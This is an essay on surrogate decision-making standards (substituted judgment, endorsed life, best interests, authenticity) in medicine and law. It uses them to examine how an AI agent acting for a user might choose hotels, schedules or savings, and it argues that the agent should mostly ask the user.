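Broström and Johansson suggest a different justification, that a surrogate who tries to see the decision from the patient's side respects her as a person with her own outlook. In their view, he should aim to be accurate, since not caring would be disrespectful, but if he sincerely tries and gets it wrong, he has ultimately done no harm. This may comfort a grieving husband, but it is less useful for judging an AI agent, because a user cares whether the agent booked the right room and has little reason to value the attitude behind its guess.

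### The endorsed life approach

Phillips and Wendler concede part of the objection. They separate two aspects of respect for autonomy. One is liberty, or not interfering with a person's decisions, and they agree that nobody can respect the liberty of an unconscious patient who left no instructions. The other is letting people's lives follow their own values and plans, which a surrogate can still do. Under their "endorsed life approach", the surrogate should choose the option that best promotes the life the patient valued for herself. They treat asking what she would have decided as a rule of thumb that usually leads to the right option.

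Substituted judgment can lead to the wrong decision when people make choices they themselves regard as mistakes. Suppose an unconscious patient needs intravenous antibiotics, and she always refused injections. If she refused them because her religion forbids invasive procedures, her surrogate has a strong reason to decline the antibiotics. If she refused them because of a fear of needles that she regretted and thought baseless, her past refusals give him no such reason. On a literal reading of substituted judgment, he should decline in both cases, because she would have.

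Brudney proposes that surrogates should continue the life the patient actually led. Phillips and Wendler reply with the example of a man who loved his family but got angry under stress and made medical decisions without considering them. He always apologised afterwards. A surrogate who continued the life he led would ignore his family again, while one who followed the life he valued would take their interests into account.

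The approach also allows for decisions with no correct answer. Phillips and Wendler point out that the life someone wants to lead rarely determines which of five favourite restaurants to visit or which outfit to wear. Others should still respect such choices while the person can make them, but once she can't, working out what she would have picked has no value for her.

Rebecca Dresser and Ho Mun Chan have questioned whether any of this departs much from the usual standard. Dresser expects surrogates to respond to roughly the same concerns whichever interpretation they adopt. Phillips and Wendler answer, in *Clarifying and defending the endorsed life approach to surrogate decision-making*, that their version doesn't always require asking what the patient would decide, so it avoids the objections to that question. Dresser is probably right about the practical effect in most cases, but the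 needle case shows where the interpretations differ. It also shows the danger that a surrogate who dislikes a patient's choices may tell himself she didn't really endorse them. He has good grounds for saying so only if she expressed the regret herself.

### How accurately surrogates predict

In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler pooled 16 studies of how well surrogates predict patients' treatment choices. Patients said which treatments they would want in imagined situations where they could not decide for themselves, and their surrogates separately predicted their answers. In one scenario, the patient was in a coma after a stroke and could not breathe without a machine, and the question was whether doctors should try to restart the heart if it stopped. The studies covered 151 scenarios, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and 19,526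 paired responses.

Surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did best when the scenario involved the patient's current health (79%) and much worse when it involved dementia (58%, compared with 50% for random guessing). Results vary a good deal between studies. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review, found a median agreement of 71%, with individual results ranging from 33% to 100%.

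Raw percentages can overstate how well surrogates know patients' wishes when nearly all patients want the same thing. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* gives the counts for 200 pairs of patients and surrogates. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, 195 patients wanted the drug. Surrogates predicted correctly in 192 cases, or 96%. Someone who knew nothing about the patients and always answered "yes" would have been right in 195, or 97.5%.

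Researchers correct for this with a statistic called kappa, which compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

Here 97.5% of patients and 97.5% of surrogates said yes, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.975 × 0.975 + 0.025 × 0.025 ≈ 0.951. Kappa is then (0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951) ≈ 0.18, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Across all four scenarios in the study, surrogates were right 76.5% of the time, but kappa was never above 0.18.

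*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) reports that, in the 16 studies, surrogates predicted no better when the patient had picked them or had talked with them about treatment. Several studies also found that doctors predicted worse than surrogates did.

Later trials of structured planning had more hopeful, though mixed, results. In *Effectiveness of an Advance Care Planning Intervention in Adults Receiving Dialysis*, a randomised trial with 426 patient-surrogate pairs, those who went through a planning programme agreed more on the goals of end-of-life care than those who received usual care. *Advance care planning for the severely ill in the hospital*, a Swiss trial with 115 patients, found that surrogates or doctors knew the patient's wishes in 62% of cases after planning with a trained facilitator, compared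 with 30% in the control group. Even so, patients' wishes were no more likely to be fulfilled, except about where they received their last care. In *Do surrogates predict patient preferences more accurately after a physician-led discussion*, agreement stayed the same or rose on all 12 questions, but the gains were small enough to be due to chance. Talking may mainly help surrogates learn wishes that the patient has already formed, and help less with situations that neither of them thought to discuss.

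Surrogates also tend to project their own wishes onto the patient. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, asked 153 people in relationships to make imagined end-of-life decisions for themselves and to predict their partner's. Participants expected their partner to decide much as they would. This isn't always a mistake, since couples often have similar values. But in *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, surrogates who believed they should follow their partner's wishes couldn't entirely set aside their own. An AI model that knows little about its user may do something similar when it applies its default preference.

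Some surrogates may not be trying to predict what the patient would choose. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. It also cites a review that found family members predicted better when researchers specifically told them to use substituted judgment.

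### Whether the studies can show that surrogates are wrong

Broström and Johansson argue that this kind of study could never show that surrogates fail to meet the standard:

1. The studies record what people say about an imagined future. The standard concerns what the patient would decide in the situation she is actually in, and nobody can observe that.
2. Because the standard leaves the conditions of her decision open, the right conditions may differ from those in which she filled in a questionnaire.
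3. They should in fact be better than those conditions, with more information, more thought and less influence from others.
4. Surrogates may be better at identifying this considered decision than at predicting a questionnaire answer.

The first three points are good reasons not to read 68% as a measure of how often surrogates get real decisions right. The fourth is only a possibility. A wife may know that her husband says no to everything at first and later changes his mind, so she could predict his real decision correctly even if she gets his questionnaire answers wrong. But nobody has shown that this is common, and Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that stress and grief make surrogates less accurate at the bedside. The studies therefore give us little reason to trust surrogates, even though they can't prove that surrogates are wrong.

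Broström argues separately that a standard can describe the right decision without being a good instruction for reaching it. If surrogates often fail to predict what the patient would have chosen, that is a reason to look for a better way to find out, but choosing as the patient would have could still be the right aim.

Patients sometimes change their minds, which limits how accurate any predictor can be. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences in ways that were hard to predict.

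### Predicting from people like the patient

In 2007, Shalowitz and colleagues tested a rule that uses no information about the individual patient. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise doesn't want it. They took the threshold from surveys of the American public. In scenarios where they could compare the rule with surrogates, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates, who knew the patient well, were right 78.4% of the time. These scenarios were probably easier than average, which would explain why the surrogates did better than their usual 68%.

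Annette Rid and David Wendler developed this idea into the Patient Preference Predictor in 2014. They proposed large surveys that would link treatment preferences to characteristics such as age, sex, education and religion. A statistical model would estimate what an incapacitated patient would want from the answers of similar people. Funer and Hempeler describe three roles that Rid and Wendler considered for the predictor. It could inform the discussion, serve as a weak default that a surrogate can overrule by objecting, or serve as a strong default that only a compelling reason can override.

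In a survey of 1,169 people, 78.9% said they would want an AI-based patient preference predictor to play a part if a car accident left them unable to decide, and 15.2% said they would not (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025, *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*).

The main objection is that a patient's age and religion are not her reasons. If 90% of people like her would refuse antibiotics, the prediction that she would refuse them may well be correct, but it isn't based on what she herself cares about.

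### Predicting from the patient's own words

In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a Personalised Patient Preference Predictor to meet this objection. It would be a large language model fine-tuned, or trained further, on material such as the patient's emails, medical records and social media posts. They have not yet finished and tested a prototype. Supporters point to two other results, which measure different things.

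The first comes from *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), which Georg Starke and colleagues published in *NEJM AI*. They trained three models on survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland: one on demographic data, one on data that medical records are likely to contain, and one on richer information about personal preferences. The models predicted whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. The best accuracy was 70.6%, averaged over five rounds of training on four-fifths of the data and testing on the rest. All three models predicted more accurately than the people's own partners.

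The 70.6% is therefore the share of correct predictions about a single yes-or-no question. It can't be compared directly with the 68% for surrogates because the questions were different. The partners' lower score on the same question is better evidence that the models add something. None of the three was a language model fine-tuned on personal writing.

The second result, about 85%, comes from researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind who simulated 1,052 real people. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, describe the method. Each person gave a two-hour interview, and a language model used the transcript to answer a general survey of social attitudes as that person would. The participants themselves took the survey twice, two weeks apart, and didn't always give the same answers. The 85% is the simulation's accuracy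 divided by the participants' consistency with themselves:

85% ≈ (share of answers the simulation got right) / (share of answers the person repeated)

If people repeated 80% of their own answers, for example, the simulation would have got 0.85 × 80% = 68% of all answers right. Earp and colleagues write that accuracy of something like 85% on medical questions would be much better than most human surrogates achieve. That would be true if a simulation got 85% of all answers right, but the interview study doesn't show that one can, and its survey had little to do with medical treatment.

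### Marchegiani's dilemma

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that a personalised predictor has no good use whatever its accuracy:

1. The patient's digital records either contain evidence of her own views that bears on the decision, or they don't.
2. If they do, the surrogate would be better off reading that evidence directly, so the predictor is unnecessary.
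3. If they don't, the model fills the gap with patterns from its general training data, so its answer isn't based on her values. It is then unhelpful, and also misleading, because it appears to be personal.

Her main example is Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash and would be completely paralysed if she survived. Suppose Alice wrote to a close friend a month ago that she could imagine nothing worse than paralysis with severe brain damage. The predictor's output would probably be that she doesn't want life support, but the family would learn more from the message, because it shows when she wrote it, to whom and how seriously. In another version, Alice belonged for years to a church that condemns withdrawing life support, and her records are full of statements agreeing with it. Recently she has confided doubts to one friend while telling her family what they want to hear. A fine-tuned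 model is likely to repeat the view that appears most often in its training data, even if she no longer holds it.

Marchegiani would instead build a Patient Preference Retriever. It would search the patient's records and quote relevant statements for and against the treatment, with dates and sources, for the surrogate and doctors to weigh. She admits that this exposes more of the private lives of the patient and the people the patient wrote to than a one-line prediction does.

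Earp and colleagues published their reply to earlier critics in April 2026, a month before Marchegiani's paper, but parts of it bear on her argument. They say a predictor should be compared with human surrogates, who also rely on memories of uncertain relevance and are often wrong. They regard a model's reliance on its general training as a problem to test and fix, since the extent of that reliance depends on how engineers fine-tune the model. They also expect a predictor to be able to give reasons for its predictions. For example, it might cite a 1990 email in which a man wrote that he would never want to live unable to communicate, and his family could then judge how much the email matters.

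Marchegiani's answer to the last point is that nobody can reliably trace a fine-tuned model's output to a particular document, so the reason the model gives may not be what produced the prediction. A system could avoid this problem by looking up the email and showing it, but it would then be doing what her retriever does.

The second step of her dilemma is weaker because it assumes that evidence good enough to support a prediction is also evidence a person can simply read. This is plausible for Alice's message but not for evidence spread over many small choices. Suppose a traveller has booked forty hotels, usually paying $30 more for one extra point of guest rating and usually refusing to pay $60 more. No single booking shows what a point is worth to her, but together they suggest a figure between $30 and $60. Someone has to calculate that figure, and showing her the forty receipts would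 not be a substitute.

Earp and colleagues, who include Wendler, have moved towards Phillips and Wendler's view of what a predictor should predict. They now say that it should identify treatments that fit the patient's deeper values, even where fear or weakness of will would have led her to choose something else. This makes the predictor harder to test, because deeper values can't be checked as easily as survey answers.

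### From treatment decisions to everyday exchanges

Most patients have never faced the decision that their surrogate has to make. An agent that books hotels may have years of a traveller's similar choices to learn from. It can estimate how she trades one interest against another from thirty of her bookings, then check whether the estimate predicts another ten. It can also find out later whether she liked the room, whereas a surrogate may never learn whether he was right about a patient who died. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest testing models of a person's future preferences in lower-stakes settings for much the same reason.

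But people think much less about a hotel booking than about life support. The traveller may have taken the first acceptable room she saw on her phone, or stayed somewhere expensive because her employer was paying. If an agent made thirty of the forty bookings and she never objected, the record partly reflects the defaults of the agent's underlying model. A program that learns from those bookings could assign more and more confidence to tastes she never had.

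People also don't always endorse the choices they make often. The user who skipped exercise for ten weeks whenever work needed the evening would probably skip it again, so an agent that predicts his choices well will book the supplier call in the exercise hour. If he has written to a friend that he hates giving up exercise for work, the skipped sessions look more like the refusals of the patient who regretted her fear of needles. If he has never complained, the agent has little basis for deciding that he was wrong about how to spend his own evenings.

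Some everyday choices are like the socks. If a user would be equally happy at any of five restaurants, the agent can pick one without studying her history, and she loses nothing if she would have picked another. The choice between the two New York hotels is different because $133 a night matters to most people, even if their values don't clearly favour either room.

A long record of a user's choices helps least with an unusual decision. Surrogates predicted patients' choices about their current health much better than their choices about dementia, and an agent may likewise do worse the less a decision resembles anything the user has done before. Someone who has sold twenty things she no longer used has shown that she likes a tidy flat and some extra cash. Those sales are weak evidence of whether she would sell her late father's camera, and a single message about what the camera means to her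 would be better evidence.

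## Best interests, or deciding what is good for the person

When nobody knows enough about a patient to say what she would choose, her surrogate uses the best interests standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a generic form of the standard from an individual one. In the generic form, the surrogate asks what a reasonable person would want in the circumstances and considers goods that most people share, such as comfort, freedom from pain and the recovery of lost abilities. In the individual form, the surrogate asks what is best for this particular patient.

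Lawyers have mostly used the generic form because they have usually turned to best interests when they knew little about the patient. But best interests don't have to be judged generically. Suppose a woman with a learning disability has never been able to make medical decisions, but she paints every day and plainly cares about it. One drug for her seizures would make her hands shake, and another would make her sleepy. A reasonable person might choose either, but the shaking would clearly be worse for her.

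A surrogate who reasons like this comes close to substituted judgment, but he isn't trying to recreate the choice the person would have made. If she couldn't see that one thing she valued would wreck others she valued, he could protect the others.

### Three theories of what makes a life go well

The individual form needs an account of what is good for a person. Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, sorted the main accounts into three groups in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Hedonists think a life goes well to the extent that it feels good. Desire theorists think it goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. Objective list theorists think some things, such as health, friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them.

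The user with the supplier call hates early calls and keeps skipping exercise for work, although his doctor wants him to exercise and sleep more for his heart. If Friday afternoon is free, all three theories favour holding the call then, so the agent doesn't have to choose between them. But if Friday fills up, the call has to go either at seven on Wednesday morning or in his exercise hour that day.

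On a hedonist view, the early call would give him one bad morning, while missing exercise would take away whatever pleasure he gets from it, plus any good days that a healthier heart would have given him later. If he enjoys exercise, the agent should book the early call. If exercise bores him, missing one session makes his week slightly more pleasant and hardly affects his heart, so the agent should schedule the call during his exercise hour. But the same reasoning would give the same answer every week, and by the end of the year he would hardly have exercised. The agent therefore has to consider the effect of repeatedly missing exercise as well as the effect of the single booking.

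On the simplest desire theory, dropping the exercise hour is better for him, because he would rather miss exercise than talk to a supplier at seven. Many desire theorists count only the desires a person would have if well informed. If he understood the risk to his heart, he might want the exercise more than he dislikes the early start. He probably also has longer-term desires, such as living to see his children grow up.

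On an objective list theory, his health matters even if he neither enjoys exercise nor wants it. But the early call would reduce his sleep, which his doctor also recommended, so health counts on both sides. One short night probably does less harm than another missed session, which favours the early call. The theory gives the agent little further guidance, because a list of goods doesn't include rates for trading one for another.

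So each theory can support either slot, depending on facts about him that the agent may not know. The theories also overlap more than their definitions suggest. As the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, any reasonable theory holds that getting what a person values is a large part of what is good for them. An agent that knows nothing about what a user cares about will therefore judge his interests badly, whichever theory its developers prefer.

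### Section 4 of the Mental Capacity Act

In England and Wales, anyone who decides for an adult without decision-making capacity must act in that person's best interests. Section 4 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* sets out how to work out what those are. The decision-maker:

1. must not decide merely from the person's age, appearance, condition or behaviour, where the last two might lead others to make unjustified assumptions;
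2. must consider all the relevant circumstances that he knows of;
3. must consider whether she is likely to have capacity for this decision later, and when;
4. must let and encourage her to take part, as far as is practicable;
5. must not be motivated by a desire to bring about her death, if the decision concerns life-sustaining treatment;
6. must consider her past and present wishes and feelings, especially anything she wrote while she had capacity, as well as the beliefs, values and other factors that would probably have influenced her;
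7. must take into account the views of anyone she named, her carers, and any attorney or court-appointed deputy, if it is practicable and appropriate to consult them.

Someone other than a court complies if he does all this and reasonably believes that his decision is in her best interests. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* doesn't rank the items or define "best interests". According to the official notes, this is because the Act covers such a wide range of decisions.

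The Supreme Court heard its first case under the Act in 2013. David James, a professional musician, had been in critical care since May 2012. He had suffered repeated infections, a stroke and a cardiac arrest, but he still recognised his wife and son and seemed to enjoy their visits. His doctors wanted a declaration that, if he got worse, they could withhold resuscitation, kidney support and strong drugs for low blood pressure. The trial judge refused, partly because Mr James's family life was so close.

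The Court of Appeal overruled him. Two of its three judges thought that Mr James's wishes had to give way to his medical interests. The third thought that, if there was doubt about what he wanted, the court should assume he would act as a reasonable person would. Lady Hale, writing for a unanimous Supreme Court in *Aintree University Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust v James* (2013), rejected both views. She said that decision-makers must look at the patient's welfare in the widest sense, including social and psychological welfare, and try to put themselves in the patient's place. The purpose of the test, she wrote, is "to consider matters from the patient's point of view". The Supreme Court still upheld the Court of Appeal's result, because Mr James had deteriorated sharply between the first hearing and the Court of Appeal's. He died on 31 December 2012, before the Supreme Court ruled.

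Hale was clear that this remains a best interests test with a strong element of substituted judgment. The patient's wishes help determine what is good for him, but they don't have to prevail. In her simplest example, two meals are equally nutritious, so giving a patient the one he dislikes can't be in his best interests. The example shows why the generic form is inadequate even for small decisions, but it is an easy case because the patient gives up no nutrition by eating the meal he prefers. When that meal is bad for him, the Act requires the decision-maker to consider both the preference and the harm, but doesn't specify how to weigh them.

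### Deciding about someone's money

Section 4 also applies to decisions about property. Parliament and the courts now interpret a person's interests more broadly than English judges did before they adopted substituted judgment. Hale notes that the Law Commission, whose report was the basis for the Act, wanted decision-makers to consider a person's altruism and concern for others.

Under section 12 of the Act, for example, someone who manages another person's money under a lasting power of attorney may give presents to that person's relatives and friends on customary occasions, such as birthdays and weddings. The attorney may also give to a charity that the person supported or might have supported. Each gift must be of reasonable value, considering the size of the person's estate in particular. A daughter acting as attorney can therefore use her mother's money to buy a grandchild the usual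 birthday present, but she can't use this rule to give him a house deposit that would consume most of her mother's savings.

The courts can also make a will for someone who lacks capacity. Before the Act, judges did this by imagining what the person would have done in a brief lucid interval. In *Re P* (2009), Mr Justice Lewison held that the Act had replaced this approach with a judgment about best interests. He added that a court could consider how people would remember the person after death. Hedonists would find this odd, since the dead can't enjoy a good reputation, but it makes sense on a desire theory if the person cared about leaving things in good order.

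Mental Capacity Law and Policy, in *December 2026 39 Essex Chambers Mental Capacity Report now out*, noted new guidance and standards for deputies and said legislation was in sight on access to Child Trust Funds for people who lack capacity. These funds are savings accounts for British children born between 2002 and early 2011. Parents of a young adult who can't manage the money may need a court's permission to use it on the adult's behalf.

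### How courts applied the test in 2026

A recent case shows how much the result can depend on present evidence about a person rather than their past remarks. *NHS South West London ICB v RFA* (2026) concerned whether to continue tube-feeding a 60-year-old woman who had been in a minimally conscious state for five years. She couldn't speak or reliably signal yes or no, and depended on others for nearly everything. But she recognised her husband and daughter, responded to music and was not in pain.

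Mental Capacity Law and Policy (2026), in *The Court of Protection, medical treatment, and challenges to received wisdom*, quotes Mr Justice McKendrick's reasoning. He gave little weight to the idea that someone whose family remembers her as a "fighter" would be content to live like this, because people rarely have such a drastic loss in mind when they talk about their future. He asked instead whether she could recover a quality of life that she herself would value. Her family and art had been at the centre of her life, and she could still take some pleasure in both. He decided "by a fine margin" that the feeding should continue.

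*Court questions* (Evangelicals Now, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court will soon consider whether an NHS commissioning body must ask the Court of Protection to resolve a dispute when doctors consider a treatment clinically inappropriate. Earlier in 2026, the Court of Appeal ruled that it was for the court to decide whether continuing treatment was in the patient's best interests. Judges have also spent much of the year on deprivation of liberty after a ruling known as *AGNI*. *Article 8 protections after AGNI* (Mental Capacity Law and Policy, 2026) discusses a case in which the judge considered what the right to private life requires when a person's care does not deprive her of liberty.

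### Margo's earlier wish and her present life

In the *RFA* case, what the woman used to care about was consistent with what she now enjoyed. The standard is much harder to apply when they conflict. As a medical student, Andrew Firlik met Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. She painted the same picture every day, read a mystery novel in what looked like random order and didn't seem able to remember names. He described her as one of the happiest people he had ever known.

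In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin asks us to imagine that Margo signed an advance directive years earlier, refusing any life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. She now needs such treatment. Dworkin thinks both her autonomy and her welfare support following the directive. Some philosophers think the two conflict, because her autonomy supports the directive but her welfare supports the treatment.

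His argument about welfare relies on a distinction between two kinds of interest. Experiential interests are interests in having good experiences, such as enjoying a meal or a game. Critical interests are interests in having what one cares about become real, such as a parent's interest in a child's success. They don't depend on feeling the result. A sailor who loves his wooden boat has a critical interest in its survival, and we can sensibly preserve it for his sake after he dies. Dworkin's argument then runs roughly as follows:

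1. The interests that matter most to how well a person's life goes are her critical ones.
2. To form or revise critical interests, she has to be able to think about her life as a whole.
3. Margo can no longer do this, so the critical interests she formed earlier are still hers.
4. Those interests include not ending her life in dementia.
5. So following the directive is best for her, although she would have enjoyed living longer.

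His argument about autonomy is similar. He thinks we should respect people's choices so that they can shape a life that expresses their own character. Margo last used her ability to do this when she wrote the directive, so respecting her autonomy means following it.

Agnieszka Jaworska replied in 1999 that people with dementia can often still value things, and that this is enough to give their present interests authority. According to Carter's *Advance Directives* (2022), Jaworska identifies three features that separate valuing something from merely wanting it: the person thinks she is right to value it, her self-worth is tied to it, and it matters to her apart from how it feels. A woman with mid-stage Alzheimer's may be too confused to plan a visit to her sister but still be convinced that family comes first. On Jaworska's view, she still has critical interests, and the surrogate's job is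 to help her act on them.

This is a strong objection to the second step, since thinking about one's whole life seems like a lot to ask of anyone, but it's less clear that the objection helps Margo. Painting may be something she values if she is troubled when a picture goes wrong, and would be even if nobody expected her to finish it, but it may only be something she enjoys if she is equally happy doing anything else. Firlik's description fits either reading. Jaworska also argues that when someone no longer holds values, a present interest in staying alive can be more vital than an earlier interest in how one's life story ends, because a few years of dementia can do only limited damage to a successful life.

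Rebecca Dresser's simpler argument against following the directive is that a surrogate's decision can affect only the present and the future. It may be sad that Margo didn't get the ending she wanted, but she no longer wants it. Dworkin answers that we can still satisfy some old interests. Someone can still look after the dead sailor's boat, for example, though nobody can give a grown woman the fun she once wanted from her dolls. He also holds that Margo's critical interests remain hers even if she no longer understands them.

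The boat example does show that an interest can outlast a person's awareness of it. But it doesn't commit us to following Margo's directive, because that would take away her remaining years, which she is enjoying, while keeping the boat afloat takes nothing from the sailor.

Other philosophers ask how closely the two Margos are connected. On one theory of personal identity, someone whose psychology changes enough becomes a different individual, so the earlier Margo would have no more right to refuse the treatment than a stranger. Jeff McMahan makes the weaker claim that the earlier and later Margo can be the same individual and still have little reason for self-interested concern about each other, because so few memories, beliefs and aims connect them. Even so, he would give priority to the earlier Margo, since her interests belong to the longer and more unified part of Margo's life.

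### Authenticity as a single principle

Carter proposes to replace both autonomy and welfare with the principle that the surrogate should work out what the patient authentically prefers. Carter argues that Dworkin already relies on something like this, since both of his arguments depend on which decision best reflects Margo's true character. But Dworkin ties a true character to a consistent life story, and Carter doubts that such consistency is possible or even desirable. At 18, Carter was certain that a life without a career in music would be incomplete, and later gave up the idea without losing anything of value. A white supremacist who changes his mind after seeing better evidence also breaks with his past, and we don't think he should have stayed consistent.

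Carter takes a different account from the philosopher John Christman, on which a preference is authentic if the person would not deeply reject it after reflecting on it in various circumstances. Margo can't reflect in this way, so the surrogate must do so for her, using her behaviour and what she says. He should imagine Margo as she is now but able to reflect, rather than as she was when she signed the directive, because she didn't know then what living with dementia would be like. She is now consistently content, so she would probably reject the directive, and the surrogate should overrule it.

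Directives remain useful under this principle. Suppose Margo had refused resuscitation for two reasons: she didn't want to live with dementia, and she didn't want doctors to break her ribs for a small chance of survival. Her present contentment undermines the first reason. Nothing suggests that she minds pain any less now, so the surrogate should still follow the refusal. Carter concludes that people should write down their reasons, because a surrogate who knows only the instruction can't tell whether the values behind it have changed.

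The principle also distinguishes dementia from passing states. An alcoholic gives his partner the key to his wine cooler and asks her not to return it, even if he begs. When he does beg, she should keep the key if he would reject the craving once it had passed. If he would instead reject his plan to quit, the plan wasn't yet a settled part of his character.

The argument depends on which Margo we imagine. A Margo who could reflect might also recover her old horror of dementia. Carter accepts this but considers it irrelevant, because Margo will never be able to reflect in that way and nothing in her present behaviour shows such a concern. That is reasonable if the test is meant to describe her present preferences. But if we care about what she would think on reflection, it seems arbitrary to imagine her able to reflect and then ignore what she might conclude. Carter's principle is more convincing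 as a way of checking whether an old instruction still applies than as proof that the later self should take priority.

### The decider's values and the risk of paternalism

Critics of the best interests standard worry that surrogates will call whatever they value "good for the person". This nearly happened to David James when an independent specialist reported that doctors should not continue even his existing treatment, because he had no prospect of functioning as a musician again. The specialist later withdrew this opinion, and the trial judge gave his assessment no additional weight. Mr James's family thought he got a lot of enjoyment from seeing them, even though he couldn't play.

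Defenders of the standard can point to safeguards. Section 4 requires the decision-maker to look for the person's own values and consult people who know her. Hale also insisted that others may not dismiss a life that the patient would find worthwhile. Carter argues that someone who decides for us threatens our freedom only if his decisions depart from our own view of our interests, so a surrogate who follows the patient's settled values doesn't dominate her.

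These replies seem right about the crudest mistakes, but they don't remove the problem. When the evidence about a patient's values is thin or mixed, two careful surrogates can reach different conclusions, perhaps because their own values differ. Carter accepts this and thinks it would be too demanding to expect perfect decisions from surrogates, since people don't make them for themselves either. That excuses an honest surrogate who gets one case wrong, but it is less reassuring if a single AI model decides for millions of users, because any bias in its idea of a good life would skew its decisions for all of them in the same direction.

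The other worry is paternalism, or overriding a person's wishes in order to do her good. The Act limits this by applying best interests only to people who can't make the particular decision. An unwise choice doesn't by itself show that someone lacks capacity, and a person who can't weigh up surgery may still be able to choose her lunch. A user who is asleep, busy or on a flight hasn't lost capacity in this sense, so the Act doesn't support an agent that ignores her known wishes because it thinks it knows better.

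Dworkin accepts that capable people often misjudge their interests too, and gives persistent smokers as an example. He thinks we should let people choose even when they don't know best, because they are entitled to shape their own lives, including badly. An agent can therefore use a user's best interests to decide something she has left open, but having a better idea of what is good for her isn't by itself a reason to override her.

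### Spending now and saving for later

Decisions about saving also set one part of a person's life against another. Suppose a user's agent manages her everyday account and finds $1,000 left over at the end of the month. It could move the money to her retirement savings or leave it for a weekend away. If it moves the money, she gives up the weekend now and may not benefit for decades.

Whether a user is better off saving or spending depends partly on how her income will change. Suppose her well-being in a year rises with the logarithm of what she spends that year. An extra dollar is then worth 1/*c* to her, where *c* is her spending. If she is a trainee who spends $40,000 a year now and expects to spend $120,000 later, a dollar is worth three times as much to her now. Ignoring risk and any preference for having things sooner, she is better off saving only if the money will more than triple.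 For someone whose income is about to fall, the same formula favours saving. An agent that always treats saving as in the user's interest is applying a default preference of its own.

Users also disagree with themselves over time. Economists often describe this with a model that David Laibson made well known in 1997, in which a person multiplies everything that isn't happening right now by a factor *β* below 1. Suppose *β* is 0.7, and $200 saved on payday will be worth $250 to her later. In January, she thinks about her March payday:

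- spending is worth 0.7 × $200 = $140 to her;
- saving is worth 0.7 × $250 = $175.

So she tells her agent to save. On payday, spending is worth the full $200 to her and saving is still worth $175, so she now wants to spend, even though she has learned nothing new.

This conflict resembles the alcoholic's more than Margo's. If the user usually regrets her payday spending by the following week, her wish to save is the more settled one. If she has spent the money every month for a year and been glad of it, the January plan may only be what she thinks she ought to want. Dresser's argument also has different implications here than it had for Margo. By that argument, having made the January plan is no reason to follow it, but the user's need for the money in thirty years counts fully because it is still in the future. On McMahan's view, that need would count only slightly less for most people,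 since a healthy 65-year-old still shares many memories and aims with the person she was at 35.

None of this allows the agent to refuse her the money. She can make the decision, and if she asks for it on payday, the agent can remind her of the plan and then do as she says. The harder case is a standing instruction that she hasn't mentioned for two years, such as "put $200 aside every month". The agent can't tell from that sentence alone whether the plan still fits her life. If she had added "so that I can move out by June", and she moved out in May, the agent would know that the reason no longer applied.

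## Which standard fits a user who can be asked

An agent that finds a two-year-old instruction to save $200 a month can ask the user whether she still wants to. Surrogates rely on substituted judgment or best interests because an unconscious patient can't tell them what he wants. Funer and Hempeler cite studies in which a quarter to a third of adults in hospital lacked decision-making capacity when a key decision was due. Users of AI agents can lack capacity too, for example because of dementia, but most people who send an agent to book a hotel could choose the room themselves.

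### The argument for asking first

This difference supports an argument that, for an AI agent, both standards are only fallbacks:

1. Surrogates rely on the two standards because the patient can't make the decision.
2. An agent's user usually can make it, and the agent can usually reach her.
3. Her own decision has more authority than anyone's estimate of what she would decide or of what is good for her.
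4. So the agent should ask her, and use the standards only when it can't.

The third step extends Buchanan and Brock's point that a directive is a decision, not just evidence of one. Sim and Wrigley (2026), in *Proxy consent to clinical research participation*, add that what people want may not determine what they would consent to. A woman may want to keep her late father's camera and also want the $400 a buyer offers for it. Even a perfect list of her wants wouldn't show whether she would sell.

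But Buchanan and Brock are writing about deliberate, informed choices. A traveller who taps "yes" on a notification while boarding a train has hardly deliberated. Her answer still has authority because it is hers, but forty past bookings may be better evidence of what she values. An agent that needs a deliberate, informed decision from her has to give her the relevant facts and time to consider them.

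The argument also leaves out the effort of answering questions. A hotel booking can involve choices about the bed, floor, view, breakfast and cancellation terms, and a user who had to answer a question about each would save little effort by delegating the booking. Sim and Wrigley think that the need for consent weakens when little is at stake for a person's autonomy or welfare. Their example is research that observes people in public places, where asking everyone would be disproportionate. By the same reasoning, an agent can choose the floor without asking but must ask before selling the camera.

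Some users can answer questions but don't want to. Someone who says "book me something nice, I don't want to think about it" has decided to leave the choice to the agent, and an agent that replies with six questions disregards that decision. She may also accept that the agent won't choose exactly as she would. Sim and Wrigley cite evidence that people give proxies some leeway to depart from their stated preferences about taking part in research. Although she can still decide for herself, the agent needs a standard because she has told it to use its judgement.

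Other users have no settled view to report. The agent can still ask them, since a user can form a view as she answers. But the agent's wording may influence her. She might choose differently between the same two hotels if the agent says "save $133 a night" rather than "get a fourth star for $133."

The argument therefore seems right about trades that matter to the user and that she hasn't left to the agent. When a trade is minor, delegated or urgent, the agent still has to choose between the standards.

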